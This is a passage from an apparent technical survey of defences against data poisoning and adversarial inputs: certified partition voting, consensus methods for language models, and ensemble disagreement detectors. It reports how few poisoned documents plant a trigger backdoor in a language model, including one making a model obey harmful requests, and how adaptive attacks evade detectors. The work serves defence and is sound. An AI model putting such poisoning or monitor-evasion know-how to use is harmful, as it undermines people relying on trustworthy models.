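An attacker who can change only labels is much easier to resist, because the models can learn visual features from all the images without labels, and the defender splits only the labels. With 1,000 parts, this version certified the median CIFAR-10 image against 392 changed labels, and the vote was 89.0% accurate.

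The certificates also slightly understate robustness across a whole test set, because they are calculated as if the attacker could choose different poison for each image. With CIFAR-10 split into 50 parts, 67.9% of images were individually certified against one change, but Wang and colleagues calculated that no single change could push overall accuracy below 68.8%.

### Getting more from the same data

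Wang and colleagues improved the certificate with Finite Aggregation. It cuts the data into $kd$ small parts, where the defender chooses $d$, and gives each part to $d$ models in a fixed pattern. There are now $kd$ models, each trained on about $1/k$ of the data as before. A poisoned example reaches $d$ models instead of one, but the defender knows which models receive each part and can check how they voted.

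Suppose $d$ is 16 and, of the 16 models that one example can affect, ten vote for A, four for B and two for something else. At worst, all 16 end up voting for B. A's lead over B then falls by two for each of the ten and by one for each of the two, while the four that already voted for B don't change it. The lead falls by 22 votes in total, whereas the simpler proof would have to assume a fall of 32.

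With $d=32$, the share of CIFAR-10 images certified against ten changes rose from 46.4% to 50.3%. The largest gain was 3.1 percentage points on digits and 4.8 on traffic signs, with little change in accuracy. But the CIFAR-10 result took 1,600 models instead of 50, a large increase in computing for a gain of about four points.

Partition voting also works on data whose examples depend on one another, such as the nodes of a network. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) extends the proof to such data, provided that each item is assigned to a part without using the values of other items. If an item can affect two parts, it can change two votes, so the certificate covers fewer altered items.

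### Is there a limit?

Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, suggest why no defence may do much better. They conjecture that if even the most data-efficient learning method needs $n$ clean examples to classify a particular input correctly, then no defence can tolerate more than roughly $N/n$ poisoned examples in a training set of $N$. With that many, a random sample of $n$ examples would contain about one poisoned example on average, so a learner could rarely count on a clean sample of the size it needs.

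Partition voting comes close to this limit. Parts of size $n$ give $N/n$ models, and if most of them are right, the vote stays correct even if an attacker corrupts a fixed fraction of them. Under the conjecture, partition voting is therefore within a constant factor of the best possible defence, though the constant could be large enough to matter in practice. Wang and colleagues proved the conjecture only for simplified tasks, such as one in which the points in each class follow a normal distribution.

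The conjecture suggests that reducing $n$ would improve certificates. By training on automatically varied copies of the images, Wang and colleagues reached the same accuracy with about half the data on CIFAR-10 and a quarter to a third on traffic signs. They could then split the data into more parts without losing accuracy, which roughly doubled certificates on CIFAR-10 and more than tripled them on traffic signs. These gains were far larger than those from Finite Aggregation.

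According to *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (Wang and Feizi, 2023), the ratio $N/n$ is also a practical guide to how many models a dataset can support. Wang and Feizi used 1.28 million ImageNet pictures shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels, and made each network narrower as they split the data into more parts. Training 16 narrow networks took 2.9 hours in total, compared with 5.3 hours for one wide network, but running them on 50,000 images took 78 seconds, compared with 14 for the wide network.

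### Fewer parts can give stronger guarantees

The proof for partition voting makes the worst-case assumption that one bad example gives the attacker full control of a model's vote. Changing the vote of a model trained on thousands of examples usually takes more than one. In *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles Against Label Poisoning*, Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026) calculate how many labels an attacker would have to change to switch each model's vote to each other class. They then find the combination of switched votes that changes the overall result with the fewest label changes.

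Suppose ten models vote 7 to 3, and ties go to the challenger. Two switched votes would change the result, so the standard certificate is 1. If the two easiest votes to switch need 40 and 60 changed labels, the attacker needs 100, and the certificate rises to 99.

On CIFAR-10, the median certificate was 219 changed labels with the training data split into 10 parts and 173 with 1,000 parts. On MNIST, it was 356 with 12 parts and 82 with 1,200. Vote counting alone could never certify more than five changes with ten models.

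These results cover only changed labels, not inserted images. The main results are for infinitely wide networks, which have an exact solution that real networks only approximate. They also depend on strong regularisation, a penalty that stops a model from fitting individual examples too closely. With weak regularisation, more parts gave larger certificates, as in the older work.

In several tests, one model trained on all the data did better than any ensemble. On CIFAR-10, such a model still had some certified predictions with up to 1,000 labels changed, while Levine and Feizi's ensembles had none beyond 500. Splitting the data may therefore lose some of the resistance a robust model would have if trained on all of it. But a single model has no votes to compare, so its user depends entirely on a mathematical analysis of its training.

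### Poisoning a language model takes few documents

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the number of poisoned documents needed to attack a language model stays nearly constant as its training data grows. They trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Thirty-six of the models trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, and the rest on half or double that amount. Each poisoned document contained some ordinary text, a trigger phrase and then gibberish. The aim was to make a model write gibberish after the trigger and write normally otherwise.

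The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents and failed with 100. The largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so the 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest models' training tokens but only 0.00016% of the largest models'. In a separate test, Souly and colleagues fine-tuned an existing 8-billion-parameter model to obey harmful requests containing a trigger. They varied the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, and success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples.

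Both backdoors were simple. Souly and colleagues did not test whether backdoors planted in the first stage of training survive the safety training that usually follows. Further training on clean text slowly weakened a related backdoor that switched the output from English to German.

This hurts anyone who trains one model on all the data, but it helps a defender who splits the data. If an attack's success depended on the percentage of poisoned data, splitting at random would not help, because every part would have the same percentage as the whole. But when success depends on the number of poisoned documents, splitting helps because each part contains fewer of them. The table gives a hypothetical example that divides the largest model's 260 billion tokens, along with 250 poisoned documents, and keeps the ratio of 20 tokens per parameter.

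| Parts | Poisoned documents per part, on average | Tokens per part | Matching model size | Would the backdoor work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 250 | 260 billion | 13 billion parameters | Yes |
| 2 | 125 | 130 billion | 6.5 billion | Unclear |
| 5 | 50 | 52 billion | 2.6 billion | Probably not |
| 10 | 25 | 26 billion | 1.3 billion | Probably not |

With the training data split into five parts, the attacker would need a working backdoor in three models to win the vote. At 250 documents per part, that would take 750 documents if the attacker could choose which part each one went to, and about 1,250 if they were assigned at random. The attacker would have little trouble writing another thousand documents, while the defender would have replaced one 13-billion-parameter model with five much smaller ones.

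Proof would require far more than this. Under the certificate, a model counts as compromised if its part of the training data contains even one poisoned document, so guaranteeing the result against 250 poisoned documents would take at least 500 parts and a nearly unanimous vote. Each part would have about 520 million tokens, enough to train a model of only 26 million parameters.

### Certificates for generated text

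A classifier outputs one label, whereas a language model chooses each token based on the text so far. Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, explain why this breaks the ordinary certificate. A vote on the thirtieth token assumes that the first 29 are fixed. If the attacker changes the third, the models will vote on the thirtieth based on different text, and the old count no longer applies. A sequence is therefore only as secure as its weakest token. To certify it, all the models have to vote on each token before any of them moves on to the next.

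Ghitu and Wicker distinguish two guarantees. An output is *stable* if the attacker cannot change any of it, and *valid* if the attacker cannot produce a particular harmful output. Stability matters for a chemical recipe, where 2.2 grams and 2.3 grams are different instructions. Validity matters more for advice on cleaning a kitchen, where it hardly matters whether the answer begins with "You" or "To", as long as it doesn't recommend mixing bleach with ammonia.

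Validity is often much easier to guarantee than stability. If 20 models choose the next word, with nine votes for "You", eight for "To" and three for "Try", one switched vote can change the winner, so the output has no stability. But an attacker would need to switch at least six votes for a harmful word with no votes to overtake both leaders. Ghitu and Wicker's algorithm, Targeted Partition Aggregation, calculates this number by repeatedly taking votes from whichever options are ahead and giving them to the harmful one.

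Their largest test used an assistant that chooses software tools. They divided 50,000 training examples into 500 parts and fine-tuned a copy of a 1-billion-parameter model on each. The median certificate was 249 examples, or 0.5% of the data, against a theoretical maximum of 250. The vote selected the correct tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model before fine-tuning. Running the 500 models one after another on a single processor took 150 seconds per answer, compared with 0.3 seconds for one model. Training only the last three layers of each copy made this about six times faster but lowered the accuracy to 54% and the median certificate to 163.

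Guarantees were weaker in a test that used human preferences between pairs of answers, with 20 parts and three small language models. Against nine poisoned examples, voting guaranteed that the first token would stay the same for 10% to 46% of prompts, depending on the model. A run-off between the two leading tokens raised this to between 42% and 62%. For the targeted guarantee, Ghitu and Wicker could rule out the first token of a known unsafe answer for 26% to 55% of prompts. When they instead asked how many of 100 prompts an attacker could affect with the same nine examples, at least 93% stayed safe.

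All these certificates cover only the data used for fine-tuning, so they give no protection against a backdoor in the shared base model.

Ghitu and Wicker also ran a real attack that poisoned 10% of the preference data to inject topics such as Tesla or immigration into the output. A vote among 20 models reduced the attack's success rate in all 24 comparisons with a single model. Where the attack worked best on the single model, voting cut its success rate from 48.9% to 5.7%. The certificate cannot explain this, because 20 models can certify at most ten changes and the attack made far more. Each model's part of the data was still about 10% poisoned, but it held only a twentieth as many poisoned examples. The improvement fits Souly and colleagues' finding that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their percentage, although the experiment was not designed to test that.

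### When a whole source is corrupt

Splitting by hash is a poor defence against a supplier whose entire contribution is bad, because the hash scatters that supplier's examples over every part. Narang, Tajdini and colleagues (2026), in *Defense via Consensus*, keep the sources apart instead. Their method, Multi-Source Consensus Distillation, has three steps:

1. Fine-tune a separate copy of the same base model on each source. These copies are the teachers.
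2. Give the teachers all the prompts from the training data, and write a new response to each by combining the teachers' predictions one token at a time.
3. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the base model, the student, on the new responses.

The method assumes that the defender knows which source each example came from, and that more sources teach the desired behaviour than teach any single harmful one. It has two main rules for combining predictions. The *minimum* rule gives each token the lowest probability that any teacher assigns to it. The *base-relative* rule compares each teacher with the base model. If all the teachers raised a token's probability, or all lowered it, the rule applies the smallest of those changes. Otherwise it uses the base model's probability. Both rules then rescale the probabilities so that they add up to one.

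Narang and colleagues give an example with three possible tokens:

| | Token a | Token b | Token c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Teacher 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Teacher 2 | 0.38 | 0 | 0.62 |
| Minimum rule | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Base-relative rule | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.47 |

Both teachers learned to favour token a, and the minimum rule gives it a probability of 1 because no other token has the support of both. The base-relative rule raises its probability by less. This rule works better when the teachers agree on nothing. In a second example, one teacher raises token b from 0.30 to 0.92 and the other lowers it to 0.05. The minimum rule gives b a probability of 0.38, while the base-relative rule returns it to 0.30.

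Averaging the teachers would not have this effect. If one of two teachers doubles a token's probability and the other leaves it unchanged, the average still rises by half. Narang and colleagues prove that a common training penalty, which keeps a student close to all its teachers, also amounts to a form of averaging.

### Hidden preferences and unsafe advice

One experiment used contamination that nobody could find by reading the data. In subliminal learning, a language model with a hidden preference for an animal writes sequences of numbers, and a model fine-tuned on those numbers can pick up the preference. Narang and colleagues built one source with a hidden preference for pandas and another with one for eagles. Both sources also trained the model to end its answers with a joke. The student trained with the base-relative rule ended its answers with a joke 86% of the time, and its preference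 for the two animals was only 0.55 percentage points above the base model's.

In an experiment closer to practical use, four teachers learned to identify what a user's request was about, and one, two or three of them also trained on bad medical advice. The students identified 86% to 88% of requests correctly, about as many as the teachers did and well above the base model's 66%. Between 2.5% and 5% of the students' medical answers were bad, even when three of the four teachers had trained on bad advice. The rule requires all four teachers to agree on a change, so a harm shared by only three could not reach the students.

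Training one model on all the pooled data also kept the useful skills, as did merging the teachers by averaging their fine-tuning changes. But both resulting models kept more of the harm, and their medical answers got worse as the share of bad sources grew.

Requiring every teacher to agree can block behavior that most sources teach. When only three of four sources taught the joke ending, the minimum rule produced it in none of 128 responses. A quorum, which requires only three teachers to agree, produced it in 104. In the medical experiment, however, the same quorum allowed 1, 13 and 36 bad answers out of 80 with one, two and three bad teachers, respectively. The defender has to set the quorum above the number of sources that might share a harm, without knowing that number.

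The evidence is still limited. The medical figures come from 80 answers per student. The teachers all learned the useful task from the same examples, so they agreed about it more than teachers from independent suppliers would. No attacker in these tests adapted to the method. One supplier operating under several names could also fake the agreement the method relies on.

### Agreement on whole answers

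Instead of combining tokens, a system can ask whether several models could have produced the same complete answer. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, start with $k$ models, of which the user believes at least $s$ are safe without knowing which. The system picks a model at random, takes an answer $y$ from it, and accepts that answer with probability

$$\frac{\text{average of the } s \text{ lowest probabilities that the models give } y}{\text{average of all } k \text{ probabilities}}.$$

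If it rejects the answer, it tries again, up to $R$ times, and then abstains.

Suppose a backdoored model gives a harmful answer a probability of 0.9, and two safe models each give it 0.001. With $s=2$, the system accepts that answer about once in every 300 times it comes up. Each round therefore has a 0.001 chance of ending with the harmful answer, the same as for a safe model on its own. Kalai and colleagues prove that, over $R$ rounds, the risk is at most $R$ times the average risk of the $s$ safest models. The guarantee holds even if nobody can recognise a harmful answer by looking at it, such as a long program with a hidden flaw.

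They expect the method to work better against backdoors than against jailbreaks, which are prompts that bypass a model's safety training. An attacker would have to plant the same backdoor in more than $k-s$ models to defeat the method. But some jailbreaks already work on many models, and in those cases there may be no safe majority to rely on.

The main weakness of consensus sampling is that it can abstain even when the models are safe, because they can word the same answer in so many ways that they rarely give similar probabilities to any one version. Narang and colleagues tested it on two teachers that began every response with different words, and it abstained on every request. Their own method left out the opening words that differed and generated the rest of the response. In the tests with hidden animal preferences, consensus sampling rarely abstained but let through more of the preference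 than the base-relative rule did.

*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) proposes a way for a voting system to abstain less often. The system stores the answers it rejects and, if it runs out of rounds, tosses a coin to decide whether to abstain or return one of the best-supported rejected answers. This helps users who need an answer, but an abstention also shows that the models could not agree, so an operator who treats abstentions as warnings would lose about half of them.

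## Flagging adversarial inputs

Training models on separate data limits what an attacker can achieve by planting examples, but it doesn't guarantee any protection against an attacker who alters the input instead. Whether the models disagree about an altered picture depends on how the attacker made it and which of the models the attacker could study.

### How far an attack carries over

A classifier divides the space of possible images into regions, one for each label. An attacker makes an adversarial input by altering an image so that it crosses the boundary of its region, often with the smallest change that works. The boundary's exact position depends on the model's parameters, so the altered image may still be on the correct side in a model with different parameters. In that case, the two models give it different labels.

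A simplified calculation shows how much protection to expect. Suppose that, near one image, every member responds linearly to small changes, and that a change of size 1 is just enough to fool any one of them. Let $c$ be the cosine of the angle between any two members' gradients. An attacker who can study only one member, and follows its gradient, needs a change of size $1/c$ to fool a second. With $c=0.5$, that is twice as large. But an attacker who can study all $k$ members can fool every one of them with a change of size

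$$\sqrt{\frac{k}{1+(k-1)c}}.$$

With $c=0.5$, this comes to 1.15 for two members and 1.29 for five, and it never exceeds 1.41 for any number of members. Five members with gradients at right angles raise it only to 2.24. The expression under the root is the earlier formula for the effective number of votes, with the cosine in place of the error correlation. Real networks are not linear, but the experiments show a similar pattern. Ensembles hinder attackers who can't study the members more than attackers who can.

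Measured transfer rates vary widely, partly because they depend on how much the attacker may change the image. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) trained two models on separate halves of MNIST and built adversarial inputs using only one of them. The other model misclassified 98% of these inputs, but the average change was about 2.5 times what a direct attack on a single model needed. On CIFAR-10, they found that inputs had to change about four times as much to transfer. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) limited the size of the change in their tests. They report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that the best transfer attacks usually succeed less than half the time.

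Adversarial inputs can also transfer between detectors much better in one direction than the other. In *Adversarial Example Defenses*, He, Wei and colleagues (2017) built inputs to evade each of three CIFAR-10 detectors separately. Inputs that evaded the third detector evaded the other two only 18% and 21% of the time, but inputs made for either of those evaded the third at least 92% of the time.

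*The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) proves that if an alteration fools each member independently, the chance that it fools a majority falls exponentially as members are added. For example, an alteration that fools each of five members with probability 0.3 would fool all five only 0.2% of the time. The paper also proves a version for weakly correlated members. But the failures need not be independent if an attacker can study the members and search for an alteration that fools all of them.

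A disagreement monitor is harder to evade than a vote in one respect, because the attacker must make the members give the same wrong label. If they give different wrong labels, the monitor still flags the input.

### Training five models to disagree about noise

Bagnall, Bunescu and Stewart (2017), in *Training Ensembles to Detect Adversarial Examples*, tried to produce that kind of disagreement deliberately. The diversity rewards described earlier make members differ on the training images themselves. Bagnall and colleagues instead rewarded accuracy on clean images and disagreement on noisy copies of them. For $M$ members, the loss is

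$$-\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m}\ln p_m(y\mid x)+\lambda\,\frac{2}{M(M-1)}\sum_{m<n}\sum_{c}p_m(c\mid\tilde x)\,p_n(c\mid\tilde x).$$

The first term is small when the members give the correct label $y$ a high probability on the clean image $x$. The second measures their agreement on $\tilde x$, the same image with a little random noise added to every pixel, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily that agreement is penalized. For each pair of members, the inner sum is the chance that two labels match when one is drawn at random from each member's probabilities. With two labels, the sum is 0.82 if both members give "stop" a probability of 0.9, and 0.18 if one gives it 0.9 and the other 0.1. The penalty applies even when the members agree on the correct label.

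To score a new image, each member ranks the labels, starting from 0 for its first choice. The monitor adds up the ranks for each label, and the lowest total is the disagreement score. On CIFAR-10, the ensemble had five members and flagged any image that scored above 5. If three sign readers ranked "stop" first and the other two ranked it second, the score would be 2, which is too low to set off the alarm. A three-to-two split sets off the alarm only if each side ranks the other's choice low, so many splits between two close alternatives are not flagged.

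Bagnall and colleagues tried several attacks. The fast gradient sign method is the simplest and changes the image in a single step, while the basic iterative method takes many small steps. DeepFool searches for the smallest change that alters the label. Carlini and Wagner's C&W attack searches for a small change that produces a chosen wrong label. The attackers knew the ensemble members' parameters and training data in every row of the table except the last. The last column, calculated from the published rates, gives the share of all images that the ensemble both misclassified and failed to flag.

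| CIFAR-10 images | Flagged | Accuracy on unflagged images | Wrong and unflagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 4.6% | 83.9% | 15% |
| Harmless random noise | 39.2% | 83.9% | 10% |
| Fast gradient sign | 99.8% | 13.6% | 0.2% |
| C&W | 68.1% | 6.3% | 30% |
| DeepFool | 42.6% | 38.6% | 35% |
| Basic iterative | 48.8% | 2.0% | 50% |
| Basic iterative, also targeting agreement | 27.1% | 32.2% | 49% |
| C&W, by an attacker unaware of the ensemble | 6.4% | 50.0% | 47% |

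The 99.8% figure is the least informative because Bagnall and colleagues chose the training noise level partly by how well the ensemble detected this same one-step attack, which is also the weakest of the four.

When the basic iterative attack also targeted agreement, the ensemble flagged 27.1% of the images instead of 48.8%. But it also classified more of them correctly, so the share it misclassified without flagging hardly changed. When the attack put more weight on agreement, the ensemble flagged only 7.9% and still classified 57% correctly. This supports the method, since it suggests that fooling the members partly conflicts with keeping them in agreement, at least for this attack.

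The last row is more worrying because an attacker who knew nothing about the ensemble got 47% of the images through, and the ensemble flagged them hardly more often than clean ones. Inputs made for another model evidently also worked against most of the members at once.

The ensemble's response to noise would also be a problem in practice. It flagged 39.2% of harmlessly noisy images, behavior that its training rewards. A car using such a monitor might raise frequent false alarms when its camera produces grainy images at dusk.

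### When the attacker knows the defence

An adaptive attacker is a fairer test of a monitor than one who ignores it, because the latter is easier to defend against. He et al. tested three combined defences against adaptive attackers who knew every parameter and how the defence worked. They randomly selected 100 test images per dataset and used those that the model classified correctly.

One of the defences, feature squeezing, runs a single classifier on an image and two copies of it, one with fewer colours and one smoothed, then flags the image if the outputs differ too much. The attack evaded it every time. On CIFAR-10, the adversarial images had an average disagreement score of 0.168, compared with 0.225 for the originals, so by this measure they looked more normal than the originals.

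Another defence combined one classifier trained on all ten MNIST digits with specialists that were each trained on only some of them. The idea was that an attacker could not fool the general classifier and the specialists at the same time. For every image they tried, He et al. found alterations that made all the relevant classifiers agree on a wrong digit. These alterations were 81% larger than those for a single classifier, but still small.

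They also combined the three CIFAR-10 detectors from their transfer test and flagged an image if any of them classed it as adversarial. Evading all three took 60% more distortion than fooling the unprotected network, and the changes remained invisible. Combining defences increased the distortion needed by amounts close to those in the linear calculation, but not by enough to stop the attack.

Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors against attackers with three levels of knowledge: unaware of the detector, aware of its design but not its parameters, and fully informed. The fully informed attacker evaded all ten. One detector caught 98.5% of the unaware attacker's inputs on MNIST, but the fully informed attacker succeeded every time with changes only 10% larger.

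Of the ten detectors Carlini and Wagner tested, the hardest to evade was also the closest to comparing models. It ran one network 30 times with dropout and flagged inputs on which the outputs varied. On CIFAR-10 it caught 95% of the inputs from an attacker who didn't know about the detector. Carlini and Wagner's first attempt to evade it failed, with 60% of the inputs still detected. A better-designed attack then succeeded 98% of the time, although it needed about five times the usual distortion on CIFAR-10. The altered pictures still looked normal, but they called the detector the only one of the ten that was "not completely broken". If they had stopped after the first attempt, they would have reported that the detector resists attackers who know about it.

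By 2020, most researchers proposing defences had begun to test them against adaptive attackers, but often not very well. Tramèr and colleagues re-examined thirteen published defences and defeated all of them using known techniques. Three were ensembles designed to make an attack on one member fail on another. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) re-examined and defeated a defence that takes predictions from several layers of one network, using copies of the image at several resolutions. The attackers in the table had full knowledge of the defence.

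| Defence | How the members differ | Accuracy under the original attacks | Accuracy after the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error-correcting codes | Each learns a different two-way grouping of the classes | 57% | Under 5% |
| Ensemble diversity | Training rewards differences among the less likely labels | 48% | 0% |
| EMPIR | Each stores its numbers with different precision | 13.5%, with larger changes allowed | 1.5% |
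| Ensemble Everything Everywhere | Different layers of one network | 62% | 11% |

All four rows are for CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, the last defence's accuracy fell from 48% to 14%. The original evaluations failed mostly because some attacks stopped too early and some defences contained operations that made the gradients useless without making the model harder to fool. Ensemble Everything Everywhere kept an accuracy of 61.8% under a standard automated attack, so passing such a test isn't enough to show that a defence is robust.

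Testers can make mistakes too. An earlier version of Zhang and colleagues' report contained a bug that let the attack change images ten times as much as the rules allowed. The defence's creator found the bug. The 11% figure comes from the corrected version, which used 100 test images and models without adversarial training.

These four results measure the ensembles' combined answers rather than the disagreement among their members. An attacker could win EMPIR's majority vote by fooling two of its three members, but a monitor might then have noticed that the third disagreed. As an exercise for readers, Tramèr and colleagues ask whether the error-correcting ensemble would be more robust if it rejected every input on which its members were not unanimous. One discouraging result is the attack by He and colleagues on an ensemble of specialists, which did make the members unanimous.

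### Why detection is nearly as hard as classification

Many researchers turned to detection because it seemed easier than classifying altered images correctly. In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Tramèr (2021) proves that the two tasks are closer in difficulty than they seem.

Suppose a detector protects an image $x$ up to distance $\epsilon$. It labels $x$ correctly, and it either flags or correctly labels every altered version within that distance. Tramèr turns it into a classifier that always gives an answer:

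1. Run the detector on the input. If it raises no alarm, output its label.
2. If it does, search the images within $\epsilon/2$ of the input for one that the detector accepts, and output that image's label.

Suppose an attacker moves $x$ by at most $\epsilon/2$. The search always finds an image, because $x$ itself is within range and the detector accepts it. Any image it finds is at most $\epsilon/2+\epsilon/2=\epsilon$ from $x$. The detector would have flagged such an image if its label were wrong, so the classifier's answer is correct. A detector for changes of size $\epsilon$ can therefore be turned into a classifier that handles changes of half that size, with the same error rate. Tramèr also proves the converse.

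The search in step 2 would take far too long for a real network, so nobody can use this classifier. It is useful for checking claims, though, because robust classification has a longer record of serious testing. If $F$ is the false alarm rate, $U$ the share of attacks that go undetected and $R$ the error rate on clean images, then the detector's claim amounts to a robust accuracy of at least

$$1-(F+U+R).$$

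Tramèr applied this to 14 published detectors, and 12 of them implied a classifier far more robust than any that existed. For example, one CIFAR-10 detector had rates of 20%, 19% and 5%, which implies a robust accuracy of at least 56%. The best classifier Tramèr knew of scored 10% at half the distance. The attack used to test the detector was probably too weak, although an unrecognized breakthrough would also explain the gap.

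The same sum for Bagnall and colleagues' best result is $4.6+0.2+18.4=23.2$, so the claim would be about 77%. The best classifier in Tramèr's comparison had trained on adversarial inputs and scored 79% at about half the distance. Five small networks that had not trained on any should not come close to that, and their results against the other attacks confirm that they didn't.

Some evidence suggests the factor of two is about right in practice. A CIFAR-10 detector with a mathematical guarantee had a certified accuracy of 37% for changes of up to 8/255 of the pixel range, while a certified classifier reached 39% for changes of up to 4/255.

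The argument doesn't prove that detection is hopeless. Robust classifiers might be easier to build if they can use unlimited computing time, though Tramèr doubts it. The proof also requires a proper measure of distance. The usual way of measuring a sticker, by the number of neighbouring pixels it covers, doesn't qualify, so the proof doesn't cover stickers on a stop sign.

### What defenders can reply

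A defence can still be worth having if it forces attackers to make larger changes, which people notice more easily. A physical attacker also has less control over the image than someone editing pixels. However, the measured increases are modest. Even with the fivefold increase for dropout on CIFAR-10, the changes were invisible, though on MNIST the altered digits were close to looking wrong.

A better reply is that many attackers can't see the members. The transfer results support this, as does Kariyappa and Qureshi's gradient penalty, which helped a great deal against small alterations built on a separate ensemble. But secrecy has limits. For the dropout detector on MNIST, inputs built on one model fooled another model trained on different data 90% of the time, and making the changes 15% larger raised that to 98%. Tramèr and colleagues also point out that, with enough queries, an attacker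 who sees only a model's final label can do as well as one who knows its parameters. A defender who relies on secrecy therefore also has to limit queries, and should avoid telling users which inputs were flagged.

Defenders can also train the members on adversarial inputs, an approach that *Strength in Numbers* (2018) applied to ensembles. It has the best record of the methods without a proof. In the experiments described earlier, it beat Kariyappa and Qureshi's gradient penalty, and combining the two did better still, though Bui and colleagues' version gained little against attackers with full access. Tramèr and colleagues also found that several defences made adversarial training worse. In one case, a network's accuracy under attack fell from a reported 50.0% to 0.16%. Anyone who adds a disagreement monitor to adversarially trained members should therefore compare their performance with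 and without it.

### Detectors from 2025 and 2026

Recent detectors have much lower false alarm rates, but researchers still don't always test them against an adaptive attacker. *VoteAlign* (Wan and Yang, 2026) attaches three small networks and a linear classifier to CLIP, a model that matches images with text. It averages the three networks' scores and raises an alarm only if the linear classifier agrees. Against five attack methods on ImageNet pictures, it detected between 99.48% and 100% of successful attacks, with 27 false alarms in 100,000 normal images. In repeated training runs, requiring the classifier's agreement removed 62% of the false alarms and increased the average number of missed attacks only from 1.6 to 1.8 out of 3,066.

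That is a good example of how a second check can reduce false alarms. But every attack targeted CLIP alone, and none tried to evade the detector. All the parts of the detector also use features from the same CLIP model, much as He and colleagues' three detectors all protected one network. The 99.48% therefore applies to attackers who don't know about the detector, and it would be unwise to expect a similar result against those who do.

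Olukola and Rahimi (2026), in *AMDS*, try to detect altered network traffic by combining disagreement among six different classifiers with entropy and a measure of distance from normal traffic. None of the three scores worked alone, with AUROCs between 0.138 and 0.549, but the full system averaged 0.942 across seven attacks. They also tested two adaptive attacks, and the system classified 94.4% of inputs correctly under the stronger one.

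Neither adaptive attack lowered the system's suspicion score, and a plain vote among the classifiers was 95.8% accurate against the same inputs, so the attacks were probably too weak to test the system. In the same results, the system flagged only 2.4% of inputs from the ordinary one-step attack, although its designers had set the threshold to allow a 10% false alarm rate. That is hard to reconcile with an AUROC of 0.943 for the same attack.

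*When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) measures how stable one model's decision is when the input changes slightly. Against an attacker unaware of the detector, this stability measure's AUROC fell from 0.83 to 0.73 as the allowed change grew. The model's confidence did far worse than guessing at detecting attacks, because the attack made the model very confident in the wrong label. An adaptive attacker could make detection fail, but the attack then fooled the classifier less often, a tradeoff also seen in Bagnall and colleagues' results. The paper tested no stronger adaptive attack and does not claim robustness.

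*Laws of Learning Dynamics and the Core of Learners* (2026) describes a system that passes an input to another layer of models when the models in the first layer disagree about it. The attackers in its tests could only query the system, and the paper says that these tests don't establish robustness to an adaptive attack on the whole system. It also acknowledges that an attack can make the models agree on a confident wrong answer, which a disagreement check may not reject.

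Three other detectors from 2026 were tested against attackers who took the detector into account. *USAD* (2026), a statistical test, gave the attacker full access to both the classifier and the detector on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. *GraphRectify* (2026), which adapts a detector from one network to another, used attacks that targeted the classifier and detector together. *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (2026) added a detector-aware test to its trials with five families of attack. None of the three mainly compares separately trained models, so they offer little evidence about ensembles. Passing such a test also does not establish that a detector is robust, since nearly all the defences that Tramèr and colleagues defeated had already passed one.

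### Checking a claimed detection rate

These questions can help in judging a detector's published results:

1. **What did the attacker know?** A rate measured with an attacker who ignored the detector says little about one who targets it. The attack should aim to fool the classifier and avoid the alarm at the same time.
2. **Was the attack strong enough?** With no limit on the size of the change, it should eventually succeed every time. If it doesn't, or if it never lowers the disagreement score, the attack is probably at fault.
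3. **Did the designers tune the detector on the attack they report?** Results should include several quite different attacks, each run until further effort stops helping.
4. **How many harmless inputs does it flag?** Carlini and Wagner suggest reporting detection at a 1% false alarm rate. The harmless inputs should include noisy and badly lit ones, and a rare attack calls for a much lower rate.
5. **How many inputs are both wrong and unflagged?** This is what the attacker wants, and a detection rate alone can hide it.
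6. **How much larger did the changes have to be?** The comparison should be with the same model without the detector, and readers should be able to see the altered images.
7. **Does the claim imply an implausibly good classifier?** Add the false alarm rate, the missed attacks and the clean error, subtract the total from 100%, and compare the result with the best robust classifiers at half the distance.
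8. **Does it work on anything harder than MNIST?** The detector that did best there among those that Carlini and Wagner tested, apart from dropout, failed completely on CIFAR-10.
9. **Can outsiders repeat the test?** Seven of Carlini and Wagner's ten detectors had no public code. Saving the altered images and checking them with a separate program also guards against bugs like the one in Zhang and colleagues' first attack.

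## Checking a finished model of unknown origin

Someone who downloads a finished model usually gets one model and no training data, so methods that search the data for poisoned examples can't be used. An accuracy test will not reveal a well-made backdoor either. In the contest described in *No Trust Issues Here*, the overall winners' detector classified 78% of networks correctly, one percentage point behind the best entry. It searched for internal activations that made the network as confident as possible in each class, then checked whether one class stood out, without comparing the network to other models.

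The recipient needs other models to compare with the suspect one. One way to get them is to make slightly altered copies of the suspect model. This takes little computing, but every copy starts with any backdoor the original has. The other way is to train reference models, which can be free of backdoors but require data and more computing.

### Altered copies and changed labels

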